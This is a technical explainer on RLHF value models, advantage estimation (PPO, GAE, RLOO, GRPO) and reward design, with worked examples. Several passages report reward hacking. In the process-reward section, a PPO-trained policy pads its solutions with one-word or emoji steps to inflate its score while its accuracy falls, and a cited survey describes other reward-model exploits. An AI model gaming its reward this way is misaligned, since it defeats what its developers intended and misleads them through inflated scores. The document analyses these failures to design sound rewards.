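# When a Learned Value Model Is Worth Its Cost in RLHF

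## What a value model does in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a measure of what people prefer, after the model has learned to write by predicting text. The model, called the policy, produces responses, a scoring system grades them, and training shifts the policy towards responses that score well. Many versions of the method also train a second network, the value model or critic, which takes a partly written response and predicts the reward still to come. Developers use these predictions to make the training signal less noisy, and discard the value model when training ends. The value model is often another copy of the language model, as large as the policy, so it adds to the memory and compute that training requires.

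### The training loop

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by hired labelers. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Reinforcement learning started after the reward model was trained.

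That stage is a loop. In each pass, the policy generates responses to prompts drawn from a dataset, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The reward model scores each finished response, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, that program (a verifier) can replace the reward model.

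A reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, and a policy that trains against it for long enough can find text that scores well and reads badly. OpenAI therefore charged the policy for drifting away from its starting point. With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response, the policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right],$$

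where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token, and OpenAI levied the charge token by token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) shows the rewards along one summary from such a run: 4.50 from the reward model at the end-of-text token, and a KL charge at each of the others.

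The penalty for drift can be small. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's early account of the method, gives a coefficient of 0.001. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many recipes for training reasoning models have since dropped the penalty.

### From a score to an update

The optimizer needs to turn scores into changes of weights, and the standard tool is the policy gradient:

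$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt and the response tokens before position $t$, and $T$ is the length of the response. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights $\theta$ to make token $y_t$ more probable. The number $\Psi_t$ sets how far to move, and a negative $\Psi_t$ reverses the direction. Training with a value model and training without one differ in the choice of $\Psi_t$.

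$\Psi_t$ can be the total reward of the response, but the return-to-go, $G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$, is a better choice because a token cannot affect rewards that came before it. RLHF almost always sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, although other reinforcement learning often uses a value below 1 to discount later rewards. Lambert explains that the reward concerns the response as a whole, so there is no principled reason to weight tokens by their position. If the only reward is one score $R$ at the end, $G_t = R$ at every token.

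Weighting each response's tokens by its raw score is correct on average but noisy. Suppose a reward model scores every response to some prompt between 5 and 7. Each update then makes the sampled response's tokens more likely, with a weight of 5 for the worst responses and 7 for the best, and the useful difference of 2 emerges only after many samples. Subtracting 6 from each score gives the worst responses −1 and the best +1. The 6 is a baseline, and the return minus the baseline is the advantage. The sign of the advantage determines whether a token becomes more or less likely.

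Subtracting a number from the rewards looks like tampering with the goal, but it isn't, provided the number does not depend on the token under judgement. For any baseline $b(s_t)$, summing over every token $v$ that the policy might have written at that point,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi}\big[b(s_t)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\big] = b(s_t)\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)$$

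$$= b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid s_t) = b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so the baseline adds nothing to the expected gradient. A badly chosen baseline makes the update noisier but doesn't change its average direction.

*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that a baseline may also use information hidden from the policy, as long as that information is statistically independent of the current token given the text before it. The baseline can therefore use a fixed reference answer, but not the rest of the same response or that response's reward, because both depend on the current token.

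The proof assumes that the tokens came from exactly the policy that the optimizer is updating. Large training systems generate text and compute gradients with different software, often using slightly stale weights for generation. Lambert shows that the expected gradient then includes an extra term proportional to the average advantage, so the cancellation is only approximate.

Using the expected return from the current position, $V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t]$, as the baseline makes the variance of the gradient almost as low as possible, according to *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015). Nobody knows this quantity exactly, but a trainer can learn to predict it or estimate it by sampling.

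### A learned value for every token

The learned approach trains a value model, usually a language model whose output layer is replaced by a value head, a small layer that produces one number per token. After each batch, the optimizer reduces the squared error $\sum_t (V(s_t) - G_t)^2$ between predictions and observed returns. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contrasts the value model with the reward model, which stays fixed during this stage so that the goal does not change. The value model has to keep learning because it predicts the current policy's returns, and the policy keeps changing. OpenAI initialized InstructGPT's value model with the reward model's weights, and the summarization work in *The N+ Implementation Details* did the same.

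The algorithm that made value models standard in RLHF is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[m_t \hat A_t\big], \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} \min(\rho_t,\ 1+\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat A_t \ge 0,\\ \max(\rho_t,\ 1-\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat A_t < 0, \end{cases} \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch and $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, Anthropic's setting in 2022, a token with a positive advantage stops gaining once it has become 20% more likely than it was at sampling time. This bound on the ratio, known as clipping, limits the size of an update and has nothing to do with the value model, which enters only through $\hat A_t$.

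To compute $\hat A_t$, PPO normally uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues worked out on simulated walking robots. GAE starts from the one-step residual

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

the reward at this token plus the change in the prediction once the token is in place. It then adds up the later residuals with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

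With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, each intermediate prediction appears once with a plus and once with a minus. They all cancel, the value after the last token is zero, and what remains is

$$\hat A_t = G_t - V(s_t), \quad\text{or}\quad \hat A_t = R - V(s_t)\ \text{ when the only reward comes at the end.}$$

Here the value model is purely a baseline, and the proof above protects the update from its mistakes.

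With $\lambda = 0$, only $\delta_t$ is left. The update for every token except the last then depends on the difference between two predictions and doesn't use the real reward directly. This method, called bootstrapping, sharply reduces noise, but wrong predictions make the update wrong too, and more samples won't correct it. Schulman and colleagues considered this kind of bias worse than noise and found that $\lambda = 0$ performed poorly on their robots.

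Intermediate values of $\lambda$ are a compromise that depends heavily on response length. The residual that contains the final reward reaches token $t$ with weight $\lambda^{T-t}$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a common default for language models according to Lambert, the weight is about 0.00004 for a token 200 places from the end. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) therefore follows earlier work in tying $\lambda$ to the response length $L$, as $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha L)$. The weight at the first token then stays close to $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at any response length, or about 8% at the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.4$.

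### A baseline from other responses to the same prompt

The sampling route needs no second network. The policy writes $K$ responses to the same prompt, and their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$ supply the baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each response with the average of the others:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j.$$

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation:

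$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}.$$

GRPO's mean includes the response's own reward, which technically violates the condition on baselines. This has little effect because, as Venkatraman and colleagues note, $R_i$ minus the group mean equals the RLOO advantage times the constant $(K-1)/K$, which amounts to a small change in the learning rate.

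Dividing by the standard deviation matters more because it changes how much each prompt counts. If one response in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.6, whereas if four in eight are correct, each correct one gets 1. The Dr. GRPO variant omits this division. In every version, if all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

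GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. Its usual form puts the KL penalty directly into the loss, whereas RLOO sums the penalty over the response and subtracts it from the reward. A comparison of PPO and GRPO can therefore involve several differences at once. For this reason, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, train both with the same policy objective so that only the advantage estimates differ.

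Before the first token, both kinds of baseline estimate $V$ at the bare prompt, the group baseline by averaging the rewards of the other responses and the value model by prediction. From the second token on, the value model's prediction changes with the text generated so far, while the group baseline stays the same.

### One response, worked both ways

Suppose a policy answers the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Sydney? No, Canberra". Assume the answer is five tokens long, there is no KL penalty, and a verifier gives a reward of 1 for ending on the right city. The predicted values below are invented. They start at 0.6, drop to 0.2 once the policy has written "Sydney", and recover as it corrects itself. For the group baseline, suppose the policy wrote five responses, including this one, and three were right. The other four then have a mean reward of 0.5, and the whole group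 has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49.

| Token | Value before the token | GAE, λ = 0 | GAE, λ = 0.95 | GAE, λ = 1 | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.6 | −0.40 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| ? | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| No | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| , | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Canberra | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

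Both group methods give all five tokens the same advantage, including the mistake. With the value model, the advantages differ from token to token. At $\lambda = 1$, they are largest for the tokens just after "Sydney", because the model predicted the lowest reward from there.

In the first row, "Sydney" was a mistake, but at $\lambda = 1$ it still gets a positive advantage because this response ended well. Other samples correct this. If the value of 0.2 is accurate, only one in five responses that open with "Sydney" end well, so the token's advantage is +0.4 a fifth of the time and −0.6 otherwise, which averages to −0.4. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the same −0.4 from a single response.

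That speed depends on the accuracy of the prediction. If the value model wrongly predicted 0.9 after "Sydney", the $\lambda = 0$ advantage would be +0.3 every time the policy wrote "Sydney", and training would reinforce the mistake until the value model improved. At $\lambda = 1$, the same error would leave the advantage of "Sydney" unchanged and lower the advantage of the question mark from 0.8 to 0.1, which adds noise but no bias.

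### From standard equipment to optional extra

Value models were standard in early RLHF. OpenAI and Anthropic both used PPO in 2022, and Venkatraman and colleagues describe the typical value model of those years as a copy of the language model with a value head. DeepSeek published GRPO in 2024, and after its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well with the method in 2025, the open-source community largely abandoned value models. According to Wei and colleagues, people did so to save memory, simplify their code and avoid unreliable value estimates. Qi and colleagues trace the return of value models through two 2025 methods, VC-PPO and VAPO, which fixed how value models are trained for long responses, and then SAO in 2026, which needs only one response per prompt. Several more papers followed in the second half of 2026, including *Le Critique* and *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. *Trust the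 Critic More* (2026) relies on the value model even more. If a long continuation is unfinished after 10,000 new tokens, the method uses the value model's prediction at that point to compare it with others. After more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, Wei and colleagues conclude that neither approach is better everywhere and that the choice depends on batch size, how heavily training bootstraps and how complex the task is.

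## Working out when the reward arrives and what it tells each token

The first step in deciding whether to use a value model is to write down the reward and the return-to-go at each token. A value model's potential benefit depends on how the return-to-go changes from token to token, and on whether the reward already contains a running prediction, as some toxicity rewards do.

### Four kinds of reward

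Most RLHF rewards are one of four kinds or a mix of them. In the table, $R$ is a score for the finished response, and $k_t = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the log ratio used in the KL penalty at token $t$. The $j$-th sentence or step receives its score, $q_j$, at its last token, $e_j$. $f_t$ is 1 if a classifier flags token $t$ and 0 otherwise, and each flag subtracts $c$ from the reward.

| Kind of reward | Reward at token $t$ | Return-to-go from token $t$ |
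|---|---|---|
| One final score | $R$ if $t=T$, otherwise 0 | $R$ |
| Final score plus KL penalty | $R\,\mathbb{1}[t=T] - \beta k_t$ | $R - \beta\sum_{i=t}^{T} k_i$ |
| Sentence or step scores | $q_j$ if $t=e_j$, otherwise 0 | $\sum_{j:\,e_j\ge t} q_j$ |
| Final score plus additive token penalties | $R\,\mathbb{1}[t=T] - c f_t$ | $R - c\sum_{i=t}^{T} f_i$ |

When a response receives only a single score at the end, the reward doesn't distinguish the tokens that contributed to that score from the rest. That distinction has to come from a value model or from averaging over many responses.

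A KL penalty can make the reward look dense in a training log, but Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty carries no information about how to raise the reward model's score. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the return-to-go in the second row for a method that has no value model. How much this return varies between tokens depends on $\beta$. For a 200-token response with an average log ratio of 0.05 and $\beta = 0.05$, the remaining penalties add up to 0.5 at the first token and almost nothing at the last. At Anthropic's 2022 setting of $\beta = 0.001$, they add up to 0.01 at the first token, and a trainer can treat the reward as one final score. Even the larger total depends mostly on how many tokens remain, so an average by position would probably predict it about as well as a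 network.

Scoring each sentence or step does distinguish between tokens, because a token's return-to-go excludes the scores of segments that ended before it. For long answers to questions, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined a relevance score after each part of a sentence, a factual score after each sentence, a completeness score at the end and a KL penalty on every token. The penalty for a factual error in the first sentence is therefore not counted in the returns of tokens in the third.

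What the scores measure matters more than how far apart they are. Each score can reflect how much the latest sentence changed the running score for the whole text, or it can reflect that sentence alone and be added to the earlier scores. These two designs lead to different objectives, and toxicity is a good example.

### Sentence rewards that add up to the final toxicity score

Let $\tau_j$ be the toxicity score that a classifier gives to the first $j$ sentences of a response taken together, from 0 for harmless to 1 for toxic. The score before the response begins is $\tau_0$. For a response of $n$ sentences, the natural whole-response reward is $R = 1 - \tau_n$. Wu and colleagues, in an experiment on making GPT-2 less toxic, instead rewarded each sentence by the fall in the score, which is negative if the score rose:

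$$q_j = \tau_{j-1} - \tau_j .$$

Over the whole response, the intermediate scores cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} q_j = \tau_0 - \tau_n = R - (1-\tau_0).$$

The bracket is the same for every response to a given prompt. The sentence rewards therefore rank responses exactly as the whole-response reward does.

For a token in sentence $j$, with no discount, the sum starts at that sentence:

$$G = \tau_{j-1} - \tau_n = R - (1-\tau_{j-1}).$$

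This is the whole-response reward minus a number that depends only on sentences the policy had already finished, which makes that number a valid baseline. By the earlier proof for baselines, splitting the reward by sentence therefore changes the noise in the update but not its average.

Suppose a response has four sentences with running toxicity scores of 0.05, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.58, and $\tau_0 = 0$. The last column below shows the advantage from a group baseline if the other responses to the prompt had an average reward of 0.80.

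| Sentence | Toxicity so far | Reward for the sentence | Return-to-go | Whole-response reward | Advantage with group baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.58 | 0.42 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.55 | −0.53 | 0.42 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.02 | 0.42 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.58 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.42 | −0.38 |

Using the single raw score of 0.42 makes every token more likely, including those in the offensive second sentence. Subtracting the group baseline correctly penalizes that sentence, but it penalizes the third equally, even though the third slightly improved the response. The returns-to-go computed from the sentence rewards are almost zero for the last two sentences.

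They still assign −0.58 to the first sentence, which was nearly harmless, because a return-to-go includes everything that follows and the classifier's score before the first sentence contained no information about the second. A value model could still predict what follows. If responses to this prompt usually end with a toxicity of 0.20, an accurate value model predicts −0.20 before the first token, and the advantage becomes −0.38, the same as with the group baseline. If the policy seldom makes things much better or worse after the second sentence, the accurate prediction there is close to zero and barely changes the advantage.

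The classifier's running score already accounts for the toxicity in the text so far, so a value model would only have to predict how that score will change. How much it would have to correct depends on the policy. The running score is a good guide to the final one if toxic sentences stay toxic in context, but a poor guide if the policy often quotes an ugly claim and then rebuts it, which leaves more for a value model to correct.

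RLOO and GRPO, as usually implemented for a single score, apply a group baseline to one total per response. If the trainer adds up the sentence rewards to get that total, it equals $\tau_0 - \tau_n$. The constant $\tau_0$ cancels within the group, so the advantages are exactly those of the whole-response reward and the extra classifier calls have no effect. To keep the benefit of sentence rewards, the trainer has to carry a separate return-to-go for each sentence into the update.

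*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the same construction beyond toxicity, using an ordinary reward model. Each token's reward is the difference between the model's scores with and without that token, so the rewards sum to the score of the full response minus the score of the bare prompt. In the paper's question-answering tests, the method helped PPO more than it helped RLOO. The paper attributes the gap to RLOO's dependence on good, varied samples, but some of it could also come from the cancellation just described, if the paper's version of RLOO summed the token rewards.

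### Potential-based reward shaping

The toxicity result is a case of a theorem from general reinforcement learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add to guide learning without changing which behaviour is best. Their answer uses a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any function of the current state (here, the prompt and the text so far). The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

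$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This addition does not change which policies are optimal. The potential need not be accurate or even sensible. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards along a response sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. The potential at the start depends only on the prompt, so the one remaining condition is that the potential at the end must not vary. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the standard form of this condition for tasks that end, which sets the potential of every final state to zero.

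For toxicity, the potential is $1-\tau$ while the response is unfinished and 0 once it has ended. At the end, the original reward of $1-\tau_n$ arrives and the last shaping term subtracts $1-\tau_{n-1}$, so the final sentence's reward is $\tau_{n-1}-\tau_n$, by the same rule as every other sentence. The sentence rewards therefore replace the whole-response reward. Adding them to it instead gives a total of $1 + \tau_0 - 2\tau_n$, which doubles the weight of the final toxicity relative to a helpfulness score or a KL penalty.

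The result still holds with a KL penalty, although the original theorem does not include one. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves the result for text generation without a discount, where the best policy spreads its probability over several tokens instead of always picking one. Adding a KL penalty leads to a problem of this form.

Shaping also changes what a value model has to learn. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, notes that for any policy the value after shaping is the old value minus the potential:

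$$V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s).$$

If the potential equalled the true value, the learner would have nothing left to predict. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves a related result for learners that keep a value estimate for each action. A learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with its estimates set to the potential. In that setting, shaping with a toxicity classifier is equivalent to using the classifier to set the initial value estimates.

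The theorem requires a potential that depends only on the text so far, and some methods that cite it do not clearly meet this condition. Chan and colleagues divide the final score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights. The potential in their proof contains the final score, which depends only on the current text if the rest of the response is fixed. That holds when the policy always picks its most likely token, but in RLHF the policy samples its tokens. The shares still add up to the final score, so the training objective is unchanged, but the return-to-go from token $t$ is the final score times the sum of the shares from $t$ onward. If 100 tokens have equal shares, the first has a return-to-go of $R$ and the 91st has $0.10R$, although the 91st may have decided the outcome. The average update differs from the original because later tokens help determine earlier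 rewards. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) has the same problem when it divides the score using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Chan and colleagues did find faster and more stable training, so their method may well be worth using, but its support comes more from those experiments than from the theorem.

### What a discount or a lambda below 1 changes

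The toxicity sum collapses because every difference has the same weight. With a discount, the plain difference $\tau_{j-1}-\tau_j$ no longer cancels, and the total from the start of the response becomes

$$\tau_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\gamma^{\,j-1}\tau_j - \gamma^{\,n-1}\tau_n,$$

counting each sentence as one step. The policy now pays for toxicity in the middle of the response as well as at the end, and pays less if it comes late. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a jump of 0.55 costs 0.55 in the first sentence and 0.40 in the fourth. A policy could improve its return by moving an insult to the end.

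Putting the discount inside the shaping term, as in $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, fixes this. Schulman and colleagues show that the discounted return from any state is then the original discounted return minus the potential of that state, so the potential can again be read as a baseline. *Length Value Model* (2026) considers using a predictor of remaining length as a potential for language models. It adds that the return and the shaping term must use the same discount and that the potential should stay fixed while the policy trains. A frozen toxicity classifier meets the second requirement. The usual RLHF setting of $\gamma = 1$ avoids the problem.

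A $\lambda$ below 1 changes the advantage estimate but leaves the goal unchanged. Schulman and colleagues point out that GAE is itself a form of shaping. It uses the value model as the potential, computes the shaped rewards, and applies $\lambda$ to them as an extra discount. If the value model is accurate, the toxicity rewards don't change GAE at any $\lambda$, because the value model's prediction shifts by exactly the potential and every residual stays the same.

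Suppose that early in training the value model still predicts zero everywhere, $\lambda$ is 0.95 and each of the four sentences has 20 tokens. A single final score reaches the first token of the offensive second sentence with a weight of $0.95^{59}$, or about 5%. A reward for that sentence arrives 19 tokens after its first token, so it has a weight of about 38%. Sentence rewards therefore give the offensive sentence a usable signal before the value model has learned anything.

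This help comes with the bias that bootstrapping introduces. If $\lambda = 0$ and the value model always predicts zero, the first sentence in the example receives only −0.05, even if it opened a joke that could only end in a slur. With $\lambda = 1$, it would receive the full −0.58 when the slur followed.

### Penalties and bonuses that grow with length

An additive penalty uses the same kind of classifier, but its per-sentence terms do not cancel when summed. The simplest way to introduce one by accident is to penalize each sentence for the toxicity of the text so far instead of the change in toxicity. In the four-sentence example, the penalties are 0.05, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.58, for a total of 1.78. If the policy had stopped after its offensive second sentence, the total would have been 0.65. The last two sentences hardly changed the toxicity of the response, yet they added 1.13 to the penalty.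 With the difference rewards, the total is −0.60 if the policy stops after the second sentence and −0.58 if it finishes, so it has no reason to stop.

Penalties per flagged token have the same effect even on harmless text, because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one token in 100 and each flag subtracts 0.25 from the reward. A harmless full answer of 400 tokens earns 1.0 for helpfulness, and a harmless stub of 100 tokens earns 0.5. After penalties, the full answer scores 0 on average and the stub scores 0.25.

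| | Helpfulness | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, 400 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Stub, 100 tokens | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

After 100 tokens, ending the response as a stub has a return-to-go of 0.50, while continuing has an expected return-to-go of 0.25 (1.00 minus 0.25 for each of three more flags). Training will therefore make the end-of-text token more likely at that point, as it would with any penalty above about 0.17 per flag. A value model can't fix this, because it would predict the returns correctly and help the policy learn to stop sooner.

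Difference rewards do not remove the problem entirely. An empty response is never toxic, so the whole-response toxicity reward already favours very short responses, and so does the sentence-level version. Another reward, usually for helpfulness, has to counteract this. However, the difference form does not add a further penalty for each harmless sentence. The KL penalty, by contrast, is summed over tokens, and its expected value at each token is never negative, so longer responses tend to incur a larger total penalty. The effect is slight when $\beta$ is small.

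Positive scores create the opposite incentive. Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem long before language models. Klassen quotes a 1998 account of a simulated bicycle whose designers rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Ng and colleagues trace well-known failures in reward shaping to rewards that are not derived from a potential function.

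In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with PPO. They rewarded correct answers and added scores from a process reward model, which judges each reasoning step. The policy learned to write more and more steps, until some were just a single word or an emoji. These steps scored only around 0.1 to 0.2 each, but they added up, and one response reached a return of 146. The policy ended up less accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers.

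Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step score and caps the result at zero, so extra steps cannot raise the total. The second, Delta, uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps and gives the last step only the reward for correctness. Both put an upper limit on the total and stabilized training. Unlike Delta, Clip leaves only penalties, and a shorter solution has fewer chances to incur one. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that policies trained on mathematics have exploited reward models both by writing many needless steps and by writing extremely few.

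A designer can predict whether segment rewards will lengthen or shorten answers by estimating the average score of one more segment. Wu and colleagues gave +1 to each relevant part of a sentence and −1 to each irrelevant one. Once an answer has made its main point, the background that follows often counts as irrelevant, so continuing tends to lose points. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 made the average answer almost a third shorter. Answers grew by about three quarters when they removed the relevance score, as the policy copied long passages from its source material.

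Summing step scores also makes a value model harder to train. *Stop Summation* (2025) observes that the range of possible values grows with the number of steps, whereas it stays fixed with a single final score. The paper proposes valuing a solution by the lowest score among its remaining steps instead, which keeps values within the range of the step scores. Difference rewards also bound the range, because no return-to-go can exceed the gap between two scores from the same classifier.

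### Scoring unfinished text

All of the difference rewards require scoring unfinished text, but most classifiers and reward models are trained on finished text. Zhang objects to scoring fragments because they are unlike the examples the reward model was trained on, so its scores for them may be inaccurate. For example, "You'd be an idiot" looks like an insult until the sentence continues "not to be proud of this". Similarly, a reward model trained to compare complete answers may give half an answer a low score because it lacks a conclusion, however good it is so far. Scoring only at the ends of sentences, as Wu and colleagues did, avoids the problem with unfinished sentences but not the one with unfinished answers.

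The damage from a bad fragment score depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the classifier had scored the text after the second sentence at 0.90 instead of 0.60. The reward for the second sentence falls from −0.55 to −0.85, and the reward for the third rises from +0.05 to +0.35, so the total is unchanged. At $\lambda = 1$, the second sentence's return-to-go is still −0.53, and the third sentence's moves from +0.02 to +0.32. That error comes from text the policy wrote before the third sentence, so it acts as a bad baseline and adds only noise. At $\lambda = 0$ with an untrained value model, the second sentence receives the full −0.85, and if the classifier makes the same mistake every time, training builds that mistake into the policy. An error in the final score is worse than either because it changes the goal, but it would affect the whole-response reward equally.

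This tolerance may explain why Li and colleagues got improvements from querying an unmodified reward model after every token. The same objection applies to Zhang's alternative. Computing Shapley values requires scoring many subsets of the response, and his implementation fills the missing parts with blank spaces, which produces text hardly closer to what the reward model was trained on.

A better remedy is a scorer that has learned from partial text. Gao and colleagues describe training an outcome reward model at every token of a solution to predict whether the final answer will be correct. Such a model estimates the value function of whichever policy wrote its training solutions. If it is used as a potential, a separate value model adds little at first, but more as the policy moves away from those solutions. If only a classifier for finished text is available, a trainer can cut stored responses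 at sentence boundaries and score the pieces. If the score often jumps in the middle of responses that end up harmless, this suggests that the running score is a poor baseline and that $\lambda$ should stay close to 1.

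## Estimating how much noise a value model can remove

When each response gets one final score and $\lambda = 1$, a value model serves only as a baseline, and it removes noise to the extent that it predicts the reward. Before building one, a trainer can estimate how much of the reward is predictable using only the policy, the scorer and some extra sampling.

### Three sources of variation in the reward

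Some prompts are easier than others. Responses to the same prompt also diverge, and by token $t$ the text so far (the prefix) may already show that one of them has gone wrong. The rest of the variation depends on tokens that the policy has not yet written. With $\mu(x)$ for the average reward on prompt $x$, and $V(s_t)$ for the expected reward given the prefix, the variance splits exactly:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mu(x))}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(V(s_t)\mid x)\big]}_{\text{revealed by the prefix}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid s_t)\big]}_{\text{still unpredictable}}$$

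At the first token, the middle term is zero because every response to a prompt starts from the same text. As responses get longer, the middle term grows and the last term shrinks by the same amount, since their sum, the variance within prompts, is fixed.

A leave-one-out baseline, as in RLOO, removes the differences between prompts but adds some noise, because it estimates $\mu(x)$ from only $K-1$ other rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the success probability is $p$, Venkatraman and colleagues give the variance of that estimate as $p(1-p)/(K-1)$. The mean squared advantage at every token is therefore the within-prompt variance times $K/(K-1)$.

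The noise that remains with a value model is the unpredictable term plus the model's mean squared error, $e_t = \mathbb{E}[(\hat V(s_t) - V(s_t))^2]$. The two add because $R - V(s_t)$ averages to zero for any given prefix, whatever the value model predicts there.

### A worked example

Suppose the policy solves half the prompts with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.8. It succeeds half the time overall, so the total variance is 0.25. Each success rate is 0.3 from the average, so the variance between prompts is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The other 0.16 is within prompts, since $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ for both kinds. Suppose also that the first half of a response explains 0.06 of that 0.16, which leaves 0.10 unexplained.

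| | First token | Halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Left by one average for the whole batch | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Left by leave-one-out, 4 samples | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| Left by leave-one-out, 16 samples | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| Left by a value model with error $e$ | 0.160 + $e$ | 0.100 + $e$ |
| Value model beats 4 samples if $e$ is below | 0.053 | 0.113 |
| Value model beats 16 samples if $e$ is below | 0.011 | 0.071 |

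Taking the square roots of these limits expresses them as typical errors. To beat a group of 16 at the first token, the value model must predict each prompt's success rate with a typical error of about 0.10 or less. Halfway through the response, the typical error can be as high as 0.27. A value model with a typical error of 0.2 throughout ($e = 0.04$) beats a group of four at both points, but it beats a group of 16 only halfway through. Against large groups, a value model's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from the information in the prefixes.

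Extra samples soon stop helping the group baseline. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that doubling a group from 8 to 16 samples cuts the baseline's standard error only from 0.19 to 0.13, even in the noisiest case of $p = 0.5$. A better prompt-level baseline reduces squared error by the same amount at every token, although they suggest it may not reduce variance beyond the first token. But in this example, the group baseline's squared error can't fall below 0.16, however many samples it uses.

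GRPO's advantages are $(K-1)/K$ times RLOO's, so with four samples their logged variance would be only 0.12 before division by the standard deviation. This is lower than the variance with a perfect prompt average as the baseline, but the useful signal is smaller too. Multiplying the advantages by $K/(K-1)$ first makes the comparison fair.

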